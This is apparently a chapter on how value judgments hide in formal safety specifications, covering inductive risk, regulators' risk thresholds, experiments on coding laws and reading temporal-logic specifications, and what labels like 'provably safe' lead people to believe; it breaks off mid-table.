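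In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, Douglas finds the same kind of choice throughout research on dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants. Toxicologists compare cancer rates in exposed and unexposed rats, and have to decide how big a difference counts as a real effect. A strict test is more likely to miss a real danger, while a lenient one is more likely to make industry pay for needless regulation. Only a better experiment reduces both errors, but a two-year study of 200 rats cost roughly $3 million.

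Even classifying growths under a microscope can involve a value choice. Regulators relied heavily on a 1978 study in which toxicologists at Dow Chemical gave rats dioxin for two years and counted liver tumors. Other experts re-examined the same slides in 1980 for the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and in 1990 for the paper industry, and got different results. The seven pathologists in the 1990 review could not agree on how to classify the growths, so they decided by majority vote. Maine relaxed its regulation after that review. Hiding the doses from the pathologists would not have solved the problem, because visible liver damage would have revealed which rats had received the higher doses. Douglas argues that a pathologist who calls every borderline growth benign accepts a greater risk to the public, whether or not anyone thinks of it that way.

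### What a risk limit implies

When a specification limits the probability of harm, the limit itself reveals something about the values behind it. Suppose that using a system safely brings a benefit B, that harm costs L, and that not using it brings neither. If the probability of harm is p, the expected value of permitting the system is

(1 − p)B − pL,

which is positive only when

p < B/(B + L).

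Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, illustrates this way of deciding with someone who wants to skate on a frozen lake. If getting wet is as bad as skating is good, the formula limits the acceptable chance of the ice breaking to one half, so a skater who thinks that chance is 20 percent should skate.

Rearranged, the formula gives L/B = (1 − p)/p at the limit. A limit of 1 percent therefore implies that the harm is 99 times as bad as the benefit is good, and a limit of 0.1 percent implies that it is 999 times as bad. If the grid AI has a 0.5 percent chance of causing a blackout, the break-even ratio is 199. Even if they agreed on the 0.5 percent, an operator who thinks a blackout would be 100 times as bad as the benefit is good would permit the system, while a resident who puts the ratio at 500 would refuse it.

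The formula assumes that harm wipes out the benefit. If the benefit arrives anyway, the limit is B/L, and a 1 percent limit implies that the ratio of L to B is 100 instead of 99. The formula also leaves out any extra caution about catastrophes, and it puts gains and losses on one scale even if the operator saves money while residents suffer the blackout. Using one scale requires the kind of utility normalization that determined the choice among the four power-cut plans.

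A limit on the probability of failure also means little without a stated time period. A system with a 0.1 percent chance of failure each day has about a 31 percent chance of failing at least once in a year, if failures on different days are independent. A resident who sees "0.1 percent" in a specification could easily miss this.

### Can scientists leave the values to others?

Jeffrey replied to Rudner that scientists should report how probable each hypothesis is, rather than accept or reject it, and leave the decision to whoever has to act. Suppose tests suggest that a batch of polio vaccine is free of active virus. The evidence might be good enough for a vet vaccinating a pet monkey but not for a doctor vaccinating a child. Both can use a probability to decide, but a single verdict of safe or unsafe would be wrong for one of them.

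Formal verification makes it easier to separate technical questions from political ones. A verifier can show that the chance of a blackout is at most 0.5 percent, while a regulator or legislature sets the acceptable limit. Facts and values would be much harder to separate in a duty engineer's snap decision.

Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.5 percent has accepted the hypothesis that 0.5 percent is correct, and might be wrong about that too. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he admitted that the objection was weighty. He also conceded that his account looks nothing like ordinary science, since physics textbooks present Maxwell's equations as laws without giving their probability.

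Later defenders of value-free advice would let scientists report a range, or say only that an outcome is possible, instead of giving a probability. Scientists can also make the value choice a condition, for example by saying that a dose counts as harmful for a reader who tolerates a 5 percent rate of false alarms but not for one who tolerates only 1 percent. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gives its authors similar guidance, asking them to make weaker statements where they understand less. A sufficiently cautious statement can be as certain as most facts that governments rely on.

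This defense works well when the value choice is a single threshold at the end of the analysis. It works less well for earlier choices, because, as Douglas points out, the people who use the results may never hear about them. If a world model depends on ten such choices with two options each, a full conditional report would contain 1,024 results. Dressel's *Inductive risk* uses an idealized setting to argue that the problem does not force a perfect scientist to make value judgments, but a modeler with a deadline will normally publish one of the 1,024 results.

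### Attempts to draw a line

American regulators have tried to separate facts from values. After bitter disputes over chemicals such as saccharin and formaldehyde, Congress asked for a study of whether different people should handle the science and the policy. The resulting report, the National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), defined risk assessment as using the available facts to describe how exposure to a hazard affects health. It defined risk management as weighing the options and choosing what to do, taking account of social, economic and political concerns.

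The committee thought that assessment also involved policy. Where data run out, assessors have to choose an inference, such as a mathematical model for estimating the effects of low doses from those of high ones. The dioxin study used 50 female rats at each dose, too few to detect one extra cancer per hundred rats. Finding no effect at the lowest dose was therefore consistent with that dose being safe or with every dose carrying a small risk. The committee called these choices of inference "risk assessment policy" and recommended that agencies adopt uniform guidelines for them and explain in writing which inferences they had used.

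Such a guideline is legally a rule, so people can comment on it in advance, and agencies gave this as one reason for writing guidelines. The National Research Council committee rejected moving assessment to a separate organization because the people who assess risks and the people who manage them need to talk to each other.

In 1996 *Understanding Risk*, by another of the council's committees, went further and recommended combining analysis with deliberation from the start, so that the people affected could help define the problem. A patients' group, for example, would help decide what the power-cut model should contain, instead of commenting on a finished estimate. In 2009 the National Academies advised the EPA to keep the overall concept from 1983, but also considered how officials formulate a problem before the assessment begins. MacGillivray (2019) assumes that this wider process cannot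 be value-free, because someone has to decide which risks to prioritize and which remedies to consider.

In *The Fifth Branch* (1990), a study of scientific advisers to American agencies, Sheila Jasanoff found that experts and officials negotiate the boundary between science and policy as they work. Calling a question scientific gives scientists authority over it. In *The Science Charade in Toxic Risk Regulation* (1995), the legal scholar Wendy Wagner described how agencies can exploit this by presenting policy choices as if science had settled them, partly because courts tend to defer to technical explanations and partly to avoid political blame. Pennsylvania's sentencing commission did something similar when it chose a statistical cut-off for high risk instead of openly debating false positives and false negatives.

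Belzer (2012), in *Risk Assessment, Safety Assessment, and the Estimation of Regulatory Benefits*, points out that decision-makers, like the public, need to see where the science ends and the value judgments begin. Otherwise, decision-makers can't make sure that a regulation does what they intend. A specification could easily cause the same confusion, because the 110 MWh limit may sit in the same file as the power lines' capacities, and both look like engineering data.

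### A test for sorting the choices

A simple test for a value choice is whether two people who agreed on all the facts could still disagree about the number chosen. Most of the choices in the power-cut example are partly technical and partly political.

| Choice | What evidence can settle | What it cannot settle |
|---|---|---|
| Energy delivered under plan P | The whole figure, given the demand and the state of the lines | Nothing |
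| Demand forecast | How likely each level of demand is | Whether to plan for an average evening or a bad one |
| Model resolution | What street-level data would cost, and which plans it would tell apart | Whether telling them apart is worth the cost |
| Confidence level | How many tests each level requires | How bad it would be to approve an unsafe system |
| Time horizon | How long the effects of a power cut last | How much later harm should count |
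| Limit of 110 MWh | What each possible limit would mean for households | Which of those results is acceptable |
| Weight on each device user | How many people depend on devices, and for how long they can manage without power | How many megawatt-hours their safety is worth |

Suppose that being one megawatt-hour short is 19 times as bad as holding an unneeded one in reserve. Under the threshold formula, the operator should then prepare for a level that demand exceeds on only one evening in 20, because 1/(1 + 19) is 5 percent. Forecasters can work out that level, but forecasting can't establish how much worse a shortage is than an unneeded reserve.

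The choice of model resolution can be political, although it looks more technical. A modeler may describe the grid by district instead of by street because the verifier would otherwise take too long. But plan P and plan P*, which spares all 40 device users, look the same in a district-level model. Two engineers could agree that a street-level model would show the difference and cost an extra £2 million, but disagree about whether to build it. It is fair for the modeler to decide how to build either model, but someone accountable to the public should decide whether the cheaper one is good enough.

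The test has weaknesses. People rarely agree on all the facts, and those who want a different limit often find it easier to dispute the evidence than to defend their values. People also sometimes disagree about whether a question is factual, as economists do over the discount rate. And a value choice may not affect the result. Plan P passes the 110 MWh limit at any weight below 0.25 on each device user, so weights of 0.1 and 0.2 lead to the same decision that evening.

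### Who sets the numbers for AI

AI researchers do not always separate the technical and political parts of a threshold. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) lists research that more than 100 contributors from 13 countries consider important. It excludes AI policy but includes developing practical thresholds for when a model's capabilities pose an unacceptable risk. Researchers can measure how much a model helps a novice plan a biological attack, but people who accept the measurements may still disagree about how much help is unacceptable.

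Bengio and colleagues describe conflicts over how AI systems should behave as "a fundamentally unsolvable problem", and mention voting as one way institutions already deal with them. They also suggest that companies and governments could cooperate on risk thresholds, even with competitors. That could make thresholds more consistent, but it would not by itself give the public a say in them.

Elected representatives have set some of the numbers. Under California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, a risk is catastrophic only if a model could contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in property damage. New York's legislature chose 100 people and $1 billion in the version of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025, but amendments agreed with the governor that December brought the act closer to California's. If the two thresholds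 in each bill are treated as equivalent, which the legislators may not have intended, each casualty equates to $20 million of damage in California's law and $10 million in New York's June version.

The threshold formula also needs a probability, and SB 53 is vague about it. The law covers risks that are "foreseeable and material", a legal standard that does not specify how likely a risk must be to count as material. It requires the largest developers to publish a framework describing the thresholds they use to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, but lets them choose those thresholds. California's voters can therefore hold their legislators responsible for the figure of 50 people, but not for the capability threshold at which a company starts to treat a model as dangerous.

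The European Union leaves more of the decision to developers. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, asks the companies that sign it to define the level of systemic risk they consider acceptable and to justify their criteria. They must send their frameworks to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. The office can question a company's reasoning, so it can act as a forum in Bovens's sense, but the public may see only a summary.

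The EU's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk systems, including AI used as a safety component in the electricity supply. The risk that remains after a provider has taken precautions must be "judged to be acceptable", but the act gives no number. European standards bodies are writing technical standards to supply such details, and regulators will presume that a system complies with the law if it follows an officially recognized standard. The committee that drafts a standard makes the value choice if it includes a limit, but the provider makes that choice if the standard only requires the provider to set one.

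Companies' own definitions can differ greatly from those in legislation. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A harm could be catastrophic under California's SB 53 and still fall far short of OpenAI's definition, though the law and the framework have different purposes and their figures need not match. Companies can also change their frameworks, and Bengio and colleagues note that some have recently done so when models crossed earlier risk thresholds or new regulations took effect.

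Bengio and colleagues describe publishing a model specification or constitution as an emerging best practice. These documents are mostly prose but sometimes contain risk limits. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models suggests that some tasks are so dangerous that Claude should refuse them even if only one in a million of the people asking would use the answer to cause harm. By the threshold formula, this limit treats one misuse as at least 999,999 times as bad as one honest use is good. Many people might accept that ratio for instructions on making a biological weapon. Anyone can read and criticize the figure, but Anthropic chose it and can change it without asking an elected body.

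## Experiments on writing and reading formal rules

Someone has to notice a value choice in a specification before anyone can argue about it, either the modeler while writing or an outsider while reading. Researchers have tested both tasks, but most of the experiments were small, many used students, and they dealt with laws or robot plans rather than specifications for advanced AI. Writers often made important choices without realizing it, and rules that allowed the outcome readers were checking for often got their approval anyway.

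### One speed limit, 52 programs

In 2013 Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog and two colleagues tested how people turn a law into code. They chose speeding because the law looks simple, since a car is either above the limit or it isn't. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Strict-ish liability?* describes the set-up. A sensor recorded a car's speed during a commute of about an hour. Each of 52 programmers, working alone, then wrote a program to count the violations and issue mock tickets. For the same drive, the programs issued anything from no tickets to one for every sensor reading above the limit.

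The programmers all worked from the same speeds and limits, so the differences came from what they counted as an offense. Suppose a sensor takes ten readings in a 55-mile-per-hour zone: 54, 56, 57, 56, 54, 55, 58, 62, 57 and 54.

| What counts as an offense | Tickets |
|---|---|
| Each reading above 55 | 6 |
| Each unbroken stretch above 55 | 2 |
| Each unbroken stretch above 60 | 1 |
| Each unbroken stretch above 65 | 0 |

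Choosing which row to use is a value choice, although it looks like a detail of the code, because two programmers could agree on all ten speeds and still disagree about the row. Shay and colleagues also asked whether a long offense should count as more serious than a short one. On hilly roads, the car sometimes exceeded the limit with its cruise control set exactly at it. This is a reason to allow some tolerance, but a programmer who had never thought about hills would not know of it.

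Beyer (2023), in *Can We Harness AI?*, reports that code from a group of programmers told to implement the "letter of the law" issued 498 speeding tickets for a 66-minute drive, or about one every eight seconds. Code from a group told to implement the law's intent issued one. The driver had rarely exceeded the limit, and never by more than 10 miles per hour. Beyer does not say whether the two figures are averages, but either way the wording of the programmers' instructions mattered far more to the result than the posted speed limit.

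According to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013), the programmers were third-year computer science students at West Point and had two weeks. Some received a detailed written specification that a computer scientist and an attorney had checked. Shay and colleagues recommended writing such specifications and testing the code rigorously, because otherwise the programmers' own assumptions determine how the law works. A specification would make the programs more alike, but whoever wrote it would then choose a row of the table. Shay and colleagues therefore wanted someone with rule-making authority to make these decisions, according to Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013). They also warned against leaving the coding to outside contractors and wanted the code to be open to examination.

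When asked afterwards whether they would drive on roads policed by their own programs, all but one of the students said no. The other said she would if she could add a secret exemption for herself.

Police officers make the same choices without writing them down. According to Ars Technica, most officers let drivers exceed the limit by 5 or 10 miles per hour. An officer could easily be more tolerant of some drivers than of others. Code at least makes the differences measurable, because anyone with the 52 programs can run them all on the same drive. But a driver with 498 tickets would have received them all from one program, and might never learn that another reading of the same law would have produced a single ticket.

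### Agreeing on terms and still writing different rules

Lawyers might agree with one another more than programmers do, since they know how courts read statutes. In *Encoding legislation*, Witt, Huggins and colleagues (2023) asked three research assistants with legal training to convert parts of Australia's Copyright Act into code. The coding language requires every term to be defined before a rule can use it. Like the variables in a world model, these terms limit what a rule can refer to.

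In the first week, the coders separately encoded four exceptions to copyright, which cover research, criticism, parody and news reporting. In the second week, they met for two hours to agree on a list of key terms, then separately encoded three other provisions about what works have copyright and what counts as infringement. They had up to seven and a half hours each week to code.

Witt and colleagues measured the similarity between two coders' work by dividing the number of items they shared by the average number they had written. If one coder wrote 40 terms, another wrote 60, and they had five in common, the similarity would be 10 percent. The researchers repeated the comparison after cleaning the code, for instance by standardizing names and tenses and repairing rules that would not run.

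| Average similarity between coders | Week 1 | Week 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Terms, as written | 4.27% | 57.64% |
| Terms, after cleaning | 39.62% | 84.86% |
| Rules, as written | 0% | 1.01% |
| Rules, after cleaning | 16.85% | 38.72% |

The big increase in the first row is not very surprising, because people who have just agreed on a list of terms tend to use it. But the rules would decide a case, and they were still mostly different after the meeting and the cleaning.

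However, the measure compares the text of the rules rather than their effects. A coder can express "if A or B, then C" as one rule or as two, with identical results. For a provision on renting out sound recordings, one coder wrote a single rule that excluded computer programs, while another wrote a general rule, an exception for computer programs, and a line giving the exception priority. Witt and colleagues regard both as technically sound. The low scores therefore exaggerate how much the coders disagreed about the law, though it is hard to say by how much. Running all three versions on the same set of imaginary copyright disputes would be more informative, as running the speeding programs on one drive was.

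Some differences between the coders' versions could matter when the rules are later changed. For the research exception, one coder used a single term, "research or study", while another used at least eight, which separated research from study and works by lecturers from works by teachers. An official could easily change the second version to treat lecturers and teachers differently, but would have to add terms to the first version to do the same.

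The experiment can't establish that the meeting caused the improvement. It had only three coders, who had already worked together on a larger project. Witt and colleagues also changed the provisions in the second week so that the coders would not be working with familiar text. But the coders wrote 213 terms in the first week and 139 in the second, so the second set of provisions may just have been easier to encode consistently. There was also no answer key, since only a court can say definitively what an Australian statute means.

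Witt and colleagues also warn that a coder who restructures a rule to suit the programming language can accidentally change its legal meaning. They cite "robodebt", an Australian system in which legal errors in the code led the government to claim hundreds of thousands of welfare debts that people did not owe. The resulting class action ended in a settlement worth more than A$1.8 billion.

### Adding a legal expert

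Reformers often suggest putting a lawyer on the programming team. Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024), in *Code-ifying the Law*, tested this with 19 computer scientists and six law students in 15 teams. Nine teams had only one or two computer scientists, and the other six paired a computer scientist with a law student. Each team had up to five hours to build a web tool that asks users about their circumstances and tells them whether part of the United States Bankruptcy Code applies to them.

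The researchers chose a passage that is partly precise and partly vague. It lists debts that survive bankruptcy, including child support, debts from fraud and most student loans. The precise part treats each debt separately, which no court disputes. A person who owes child support and a hospital bill may get rid of the bill but must still pay the child support.

The vague part concerns student loans, which a court can cancel if repaying them would cause "undue hardship". In most of the country, borrowers must prove three things: that they cannot maintain a minimal standard of living while repaying the loan, that this is likely to last for much of the repayment period, and that they have tried in good faith to repay. Two federal appeals circuits use a more lenient test, in which the judge can consider any relevant circumstances. A tool that includes only the first test would be too strict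 for borrowers in those two circuits.

Most of the tools gave incorrect legal advice and applied standards that were too harsh, even when the team included a law student. The participants did not notice the errors. One computer scientist said the task "seems very simple". The computer scientists spent a median of about seven minutes researching the law online, while the law students spent 31. A computer scientist who looked up "dependents" found pages about tax law and stopped searching, unaware that bankruptcy law has its own definition.

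Several teams misread even the precise part. They applied the hardship exception to the whole list, so they thought that someone who had committed fraud could escape every debt by taking out a student loan. One pair noticed that this result was absurd but trusted their reading anyway. When one programmer questioned it, his partner replied, "which doesn't seem right. But that seems like what it's saying."

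Formal verification would not have caught this mistake, because if the team had written its misreading as a specification, the verifier could have proved that the tool complied with it. Escher and colleagues found the errors by inventing debtors with several kinds of debt and checking each tool's answers. Someone with no programming experience could do the same if they knew the right answers.

The tools' harshness favored lenders over borrowers, a political effect that nobody on the teams had chosen. A borrower who trusted such a tool might never apply for relief that a judge would have granted.

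Escher and colleagues compare their experiment's conditions to those at nonprofits and legal hackathons, and caution against applying the results to companies with large budgets and long schedules. A firm that has refined its tax software for decades would probably do better than two students working for an afternoon. Six mixed teams are also too few to show how much a legal expert helps, and an experienced bankruptcy lawyer might have caught more than a law student did. The experiment did not compare the tools with human advisers, so it cannot show whether they were worse than the advice people in debt already get.

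### Would this specification win the game?

Readers of a specification, as well as its writers, could find its flaws. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested whether readers can find them. They used signal temporal logic, a language for stating what a machine must do and when. Its symbol G means that something must hold at every moment, and F means that it must happen at least once. Either can have a time limit.

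Siu and colleagues quote a formula from another paper as an example that the field would consider simple. It requires that either z stays below 1.69 from time 470 to time 491 and v stays at or above 3.31 from time 473 to time 490, or z does not stay below 1.69 and y is below 10.54 at some moment between 473 and 491. Even with this exact translation into words, most readers would have no idea whether a machine that obeys the formula is safe.

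In the experiment, 62 adults looked at a capture-the-flag game on a grid. The blue team had to reach a flag and bring it home while avoiding any red players, who never moved. Each participant saw 30 specifications for blue's plans and had to give one of three answers for each:

- every plan that meets the specification wins,
- no plan can meet the specification, or
- some plans meet the specification but lose.

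An invented specification shows why this is difficult:

F(blue is at the flag) and F(blue is at home).

This specification requires blue to visit the flag at some point and to be at home at some point, in either order. If blue starts at home, it has already met the second condition, so it can satisfy the specification by walking to the flag and staying there, without bringing the flag back. A correct version would require blue to be at the flag and, at that moment or later, at home. A reader who imagines the obvious winning plan will approve the first version, because that plan satisfies it too.

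The participants averaged 13.6 correct answers out of 30, or 45 percent. Guessing at random among the three options would have scored about 33 percent. But half of the specifications were valid, so approving all of them without reading them would have scored about 50 percent.

The mistakes were also mostly of the dangerous kind, in which participants judged a specification valid although it allowed blue to lose. They were wrong about such specifications more often than not, while they were usually right about valid ones. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped once they found one winning plan, without looking for a losing one. Residents who read the power-cut specification this way might approve it after imagining an evening when it worked well.

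### Plain English and expertise helped less than expected

Siu and colleagues showed participants each specification in one of three forms: a formula, indented English text or a decision tree. Participants preferred the English text, but the form made no significant difference to their accuracy. Publishing a specification in plain language might therefore make readers more comfortable without making them better at finding its flaws. Publishing a list of its variables might help more, since a nurse can notice that ventilators are missing without working out what any formula implies.

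Participants who were more familiar with formal methods, the mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems, tended to score higher, but the correlation was weak, at about 0.28. The thirteen who rated themselves as familiar were very confident, and no less so when their answers were wrong. A regulator who relied on such experts could not use their confidence to tell whether an approval was sound.

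Siu and colleagues also examined how other researchers had supported the claim that people can understand formal specifications. They found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made this claim about temporal logic. Three cited social science research in support. None had tested whether anyone other than its authors could interpret the specifications.

Siu and colleagues do not claim that their figures predict how people would do in real reviews. Their experiment used a game of capture the flag, which is very different from a power grid. The participants were new to the task and earned 67 cents for each correct answer, while a professional reviewer would have more training and more to lose from a mistake. But the specifications had only 17 to 49 symbols, and those for working robots are usually much longer.

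The experiment compared three ways of presenting a specification, not a specification with the vague instruction it might replace. Nobody had to judge whether "play carefully and bring back the flag" would lead to a win, and such an answer couldn't have been scored, because the instruction doesn't determine what blue will do. Readers can disagree about what a vague standard requires, but if they misread a formal specification, someone else can prove them wrong.

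### How trained readers go wrong

Earlier studies, which Siu and colleagues review, tested people with at least some training. Greenman and colleagues gave exercises in linear temporal logic, a related language without numerical time limits, to students in logic courses and to researchers who already knew it. In some exercises, participants translated between English and logic, and in others they judged whether a particular sequence of events satisfied a formula. They generally translated formulas into English well, but made many mistakes when translating English into formulas. They left out the operators for "always" and "eventually", or added them by accident.

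The meaning of "until" also caused trouble. Suppose a rule requires a backup generator to run until grid power returns. If the power never returns and the generator runs forever, it has arguably obeyed the rule as understood in everyday English. It would violate the rule in this logic, which also requires the power to return. The logic also doesn't require the generator to stop once the power is back, although many English speakers would assume that it does.

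When Siu and colleagues reanalyzed the exercises on sequences of events, they found signs of the same tendency to approve. In one round with students, participants did significantly better than chance on sequences that satisfied the formula, but not on sequences that violated it. Overall, these participants were more accurate than the capture-the-flag players. But they had studied logic, chose between two answers instead of three, and judged one sequence at a time instead of every sequence a formula allows.

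Familiar words can mislead experts too. Vinter and colleagues studied computer scientists trained in Z, a language for specifying software. When a specification mentioned real-world things, they tended to reason about them informally instead of following the logic. An auditor who reads "vulnerable household" in a specification might similarly assume that it covers everyone the phrase brings to mind, even if the definition covers only households that have registered with the operator. In the same research, years of experience predicted accurate interpretation better than the type of training did, which suggests that a short course may not be enough to prepare a citizens' panel.

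Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer reported better results from students in a specification class, who correctly interpreted 89 percent of the symbols in Z, 79 percent of the logical implications and 63 percent of the incomplete operations. Recognizing symbols, the easiest of these tasks, is the least useful for finding out whom a specification would harm.

### Asking about examples instead of formulas

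If people struggle with formulas, they could judge examples of behavior instead, and software could work out the formula. Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, developed a method that does this for linear temporal logic over finite sequences:

1. The user labels a few sequences of events as acceptable or unacceptable.
2. The software lists every formula, up to a certain size, that agrees with the labels.
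3. It picks two formulas from the list and finds a sequence that one allows and the other forbids.
4. The user labels that sequence, and the software deletes every formula that disagrees with the label.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until it cannot find a sequence that separates its chosen formula from any other on the list.

In one example, a robot has to deliver each object before it picks up another. At one stage the software has two candidate rules. The first requires a delivery after every pickup, and the second also forbids another pickup before that delivery. The software shows the user a sequence in which the robot makes two pickups and then one delivery. The user rejects it, which eliminates the first rule. The software can also ask the user to explain in ordinary language what is wrong. With one such hint, it found the correct formula after the user had labeled 16 sequences, compared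 with 20 without the hint.

Roy and Huang tested the method on 36 formulas. When the software compared all the remaining candidates, it always found the right one, and it needed fewer than seven labels on average beyond the first ten. In some cases it had started with millions of candidates. But the "user" was a program that had the correct formula and never mislabeled a sequence. The tests show that the method works when every label is correct, but not how well it would work with labels from the public. A single wrong label would eliminate the correct formula, because the software removes every candidate that disagrees with any label.

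The approach could still help with accountability. Sixteen labeled examples are much easier to argue about than a formula, and a journalist could ask why the operator had marked a particular example as acceptable. The software also searches for cases where two rules differ, which the capture-the-flag players often failed to do.

For the power cut, though, the method would not address several earlier choices. The software builds its examples from a fixed list of events. If the list omits a medical device losing power, then plan P and plan P*, which spares all 40 device users, would look the same to the person labeling them. The formulas combine events that either happen or don't, so someone would have to define "less than 110 MWh unserved" as an event before the labeling began, and no one could tell from the labels whether 125 MWh would have been better. The method also assumes one user with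 one rule in mind. If a patients' group and a factory owner labeled the same example differently, no formula could match both labels, and somebody would have to decide whose to keep.

AI assistants might help people understand existing specifications. Translating them into English may not help much on its own, judging by the results for English text. An assistant could help more by finding and showing readers a plan that satisfies the specification but still goes wrong, such as the one in which blue stays at the flag. Siu and colleagues recommend future research on similar aids, which they did not test. These include showing examples of behavior alongside each specification and asking people to choose between several specifications instead of asking a yes-or-no question about one.

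Whoever chose the examples would also have power over the result. An assistant supplied by the grid operator might show residents ten evenings on which the 110 MWh limit worked well and none on which a ventilator stopped. Letting a patients' group run its own search and add the cases it found would protect residents better.

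## What people infer from the label "provably safe"

Most residents will never read a specification, with or without help from an AI assistant. They are more likely to see a line on the grid operator's website stating that its AI is "provably safe". Applied to plan P, that line combines three statements:

- The proof is valid. In the operator's world model, the plan leaves less than 110 MWh of energy unserved.
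- The model fits the world. On the evening of the shortage, demand and the power lines will behave as the model assumes.
- The specification deserves acceptance. Keeping unserved energy below 110 MWh is the right thing to require.

A verifier can only show that the proof is valid. If people take the proof as evidence that the specification is right, they have less reason to ask about ventilators, which the model leaves out.

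The inference has some basis. *BP: Formal Proofs, the Fine Print and Side Effects* (Murray and van Oorschot, 2018) points out that developers often discover defects while trying to prove something about a system. A proof therefore suggests that somebody has examined the system closely, but that person may never have considered whether 110 was the right number.

### Where verified software failed

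*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs in three research systems that keep copies of data consistent across several servers. Each system came with a machine-checked proof. The researchers found the bugs by reading the code and testing it under bad conditions, such as duplicated network messages.

| Where the bugs were | Number | Example | Statement affected |
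|---|---|---|---|
| Verification tools | 3 | Incompatible libraries could make a tool accept incorrect programs | The proof is valid |
| Code linking the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | A server crashed when a request arrived in pieces | The model fits the world |
| Specification | 2 | A check in a photo-sharing program tested a condition that was always true | The specification deserves acceptance |

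The photo-sharing check was clearly a mistake, but the other specification bug was closer to a dispute about what users need. Networks sometimes deliver a message twice, so one of the systems had code to ignore repeated requests. Fonseca and colleagues disabled that code by changing seven lines, and the verifier still accepted the program because the specification did not require the feature. The developers replied that they had known about the omission and that their definition of correctness did not include ignoring repeated requests. They added a comment to the code to make this clear.

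None of the 16 bugs was in the protocols, the complicated rules by which the servers coordinate, although Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months looking. Mature systems without proofs had many protocol bugs, so the proofs seem to have worked well for the parts they covered. Most of the failures came from wrong assumptions about the code around those parts, and nine of the 11 bugs in the linking code made servers crash or hang.

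These systems were prototypes, and the numbers are too small and too old to show how often verified software fails today. But the distinction between a valid proof and a good specification matters more as AI systems take over finding proofs. A small program can check a proof regardless of who or what wrote it, so AI could make valid proofs easy to produce. A developer could then prove many properties that hardly matter to anyone.

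### An honest list that few people read

seL4 is a kernel, the central part of an operating system, and its developers have proved that its code does what its specification requires. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what could still go wrong. The proofs assume that the hardware works as documented. They also assume that about 340 lines of low-level code for ARM processors are correct, and they leave out about 1,200 lines that run at start-up. The proof that secrets do not leak ignores timing, so it does not rule out a program that learns something from how long an operation takes. The page warns that there are "no absolute guarantees about the physical world". Elsewhere, seL4 adds that users may expect behavior that the proved properties do not capture.

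An evaluator who trusts the proof can skip thousands of lines of code and focus on a short list of assumptions, which is the kind of benefit supporters of formalization want.

The public discussion has been less careful. In February 2018, Murray and van Oorschot found that Google listed over 8,300 pages mentioning seL4 alongside terms such as "unhackable" or "bug free". The second result for "seL4 proofs" was a page explaining why the proofs do not guarantee this. Some of those 8,300 pages may have used the words to deny the claim, so the count is only a rough sign of misunderstanding. Murray and van Oorschot think many non-experts take "proved secure" to mean secure against every possible attack, but they did not survey anyone.

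Murray and van Oorschot compare a proof's assumptions to the fine print of an insurance policy. Even experts find the theorem itself hard, and a leading researcher needed about a week's work to understand the central seL4 theorem well enough to teach it. Murray and van Oorschot also note that an attack that violates an assumption does not refute the proof, because the proof is about a model. If a ventilator stopped during a power cut, the grid operator could truthfully say that its proof still held, but a resident who had taken the proof to be about safety might well feel cheated.

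### Privacy seals and privacy guarantees

Online privacy seals show what can happen when a label covers less than people assume. TRUSTe certified websites' privacy practices, and companies such as Microsoft and eBay displayed its seal. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Benjamin Edelman, 2009) compared TRUSTe-certified sites with about half a million popular sites. The ratings came from SiteAdvisor, a company Edelman advised, which automatically tested sites for junk mail, unwanted software and similar problems.

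By this measure, 5.4 percent of the certified sites were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5 percent of the others. A seal should raise a reader's confidence only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. But about 0.17 percent of trustworthy sites had this seal, compared with 0.38 percent of untrustworthy ones. BBBOnLine, a rival seal program, examined applicants in more detail. Only three of its 287 certified sites were untrustworthy, though with so few sites the difference from uncertified ones could be due to chance.

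TRUSTe (2006) rejected an earlier version of the study, replying that 12 percent of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to change something first. Both sides could be right, because they were applying different specifications. TRUSTe required a site to disclose how it used people's information but did not limit how much email it could send, so a site could send its users hundreds of messages a week and keep the seal.

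One vendor might prove that its grid AI keeps unserved energy below 110 MWh, while another can prove only a limit of 400 MWh. If each vendor chooses its own specification, both can advertise a "provably safe" system, and the vendor with the weaker product gains more from the label.

Differential privacy is a closer comparison because it is a mathematical guarantee. It limits how much published results can reveal about any one person, usually by adding random noise. In the local version, each person's device adds the noise before sending anything. In the central version, an organization collects the exact data and adds noise only to what it publishes, so a hacker who breaks in could still read the exact data.

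Cummings, Kaptchuk and Redmiles (2021), in *I need a better description*, collected 76 descriptions of differential privacy from companies, news outlets and researchers. Most of the descriptions did not specify which version of differential privacy was meant. Cummings et al. wrote or selected six typical descriptions and tested them in a survey of 1,208 Americans, who imagined being asked for their salary or medical records. A control group read nothing about privacy protection.

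In a study by Cummings and colleagues, a description saying that people "incur almost no risk by joining the dataset" multiplied the odds that respondents thought their data was safe from hackers by about 2.6, and from police with a court order by about 1.9. Both beliefs are false for a typical central system. Just calling the method the "gold standard" nearly doubled the odds that respondents thought their data was safe from hackers. But none of the descriptions significantly increased people's stated willingness to share their data.

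### Experiments on labels for AI

The closest test of a "provably safe" label for AI concerns investment advice. Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, asked 520 people to imagine inheriting €100,000 and decide how much to let an adviser invest. Each participant's adviser was a human, an AI with no quality label, an AI with a certificate from a well-known inspection agency, or an AI with a formal proof that it functioned correctly.

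| Average response | AI with no label | Certified AI | Formally proven AI |
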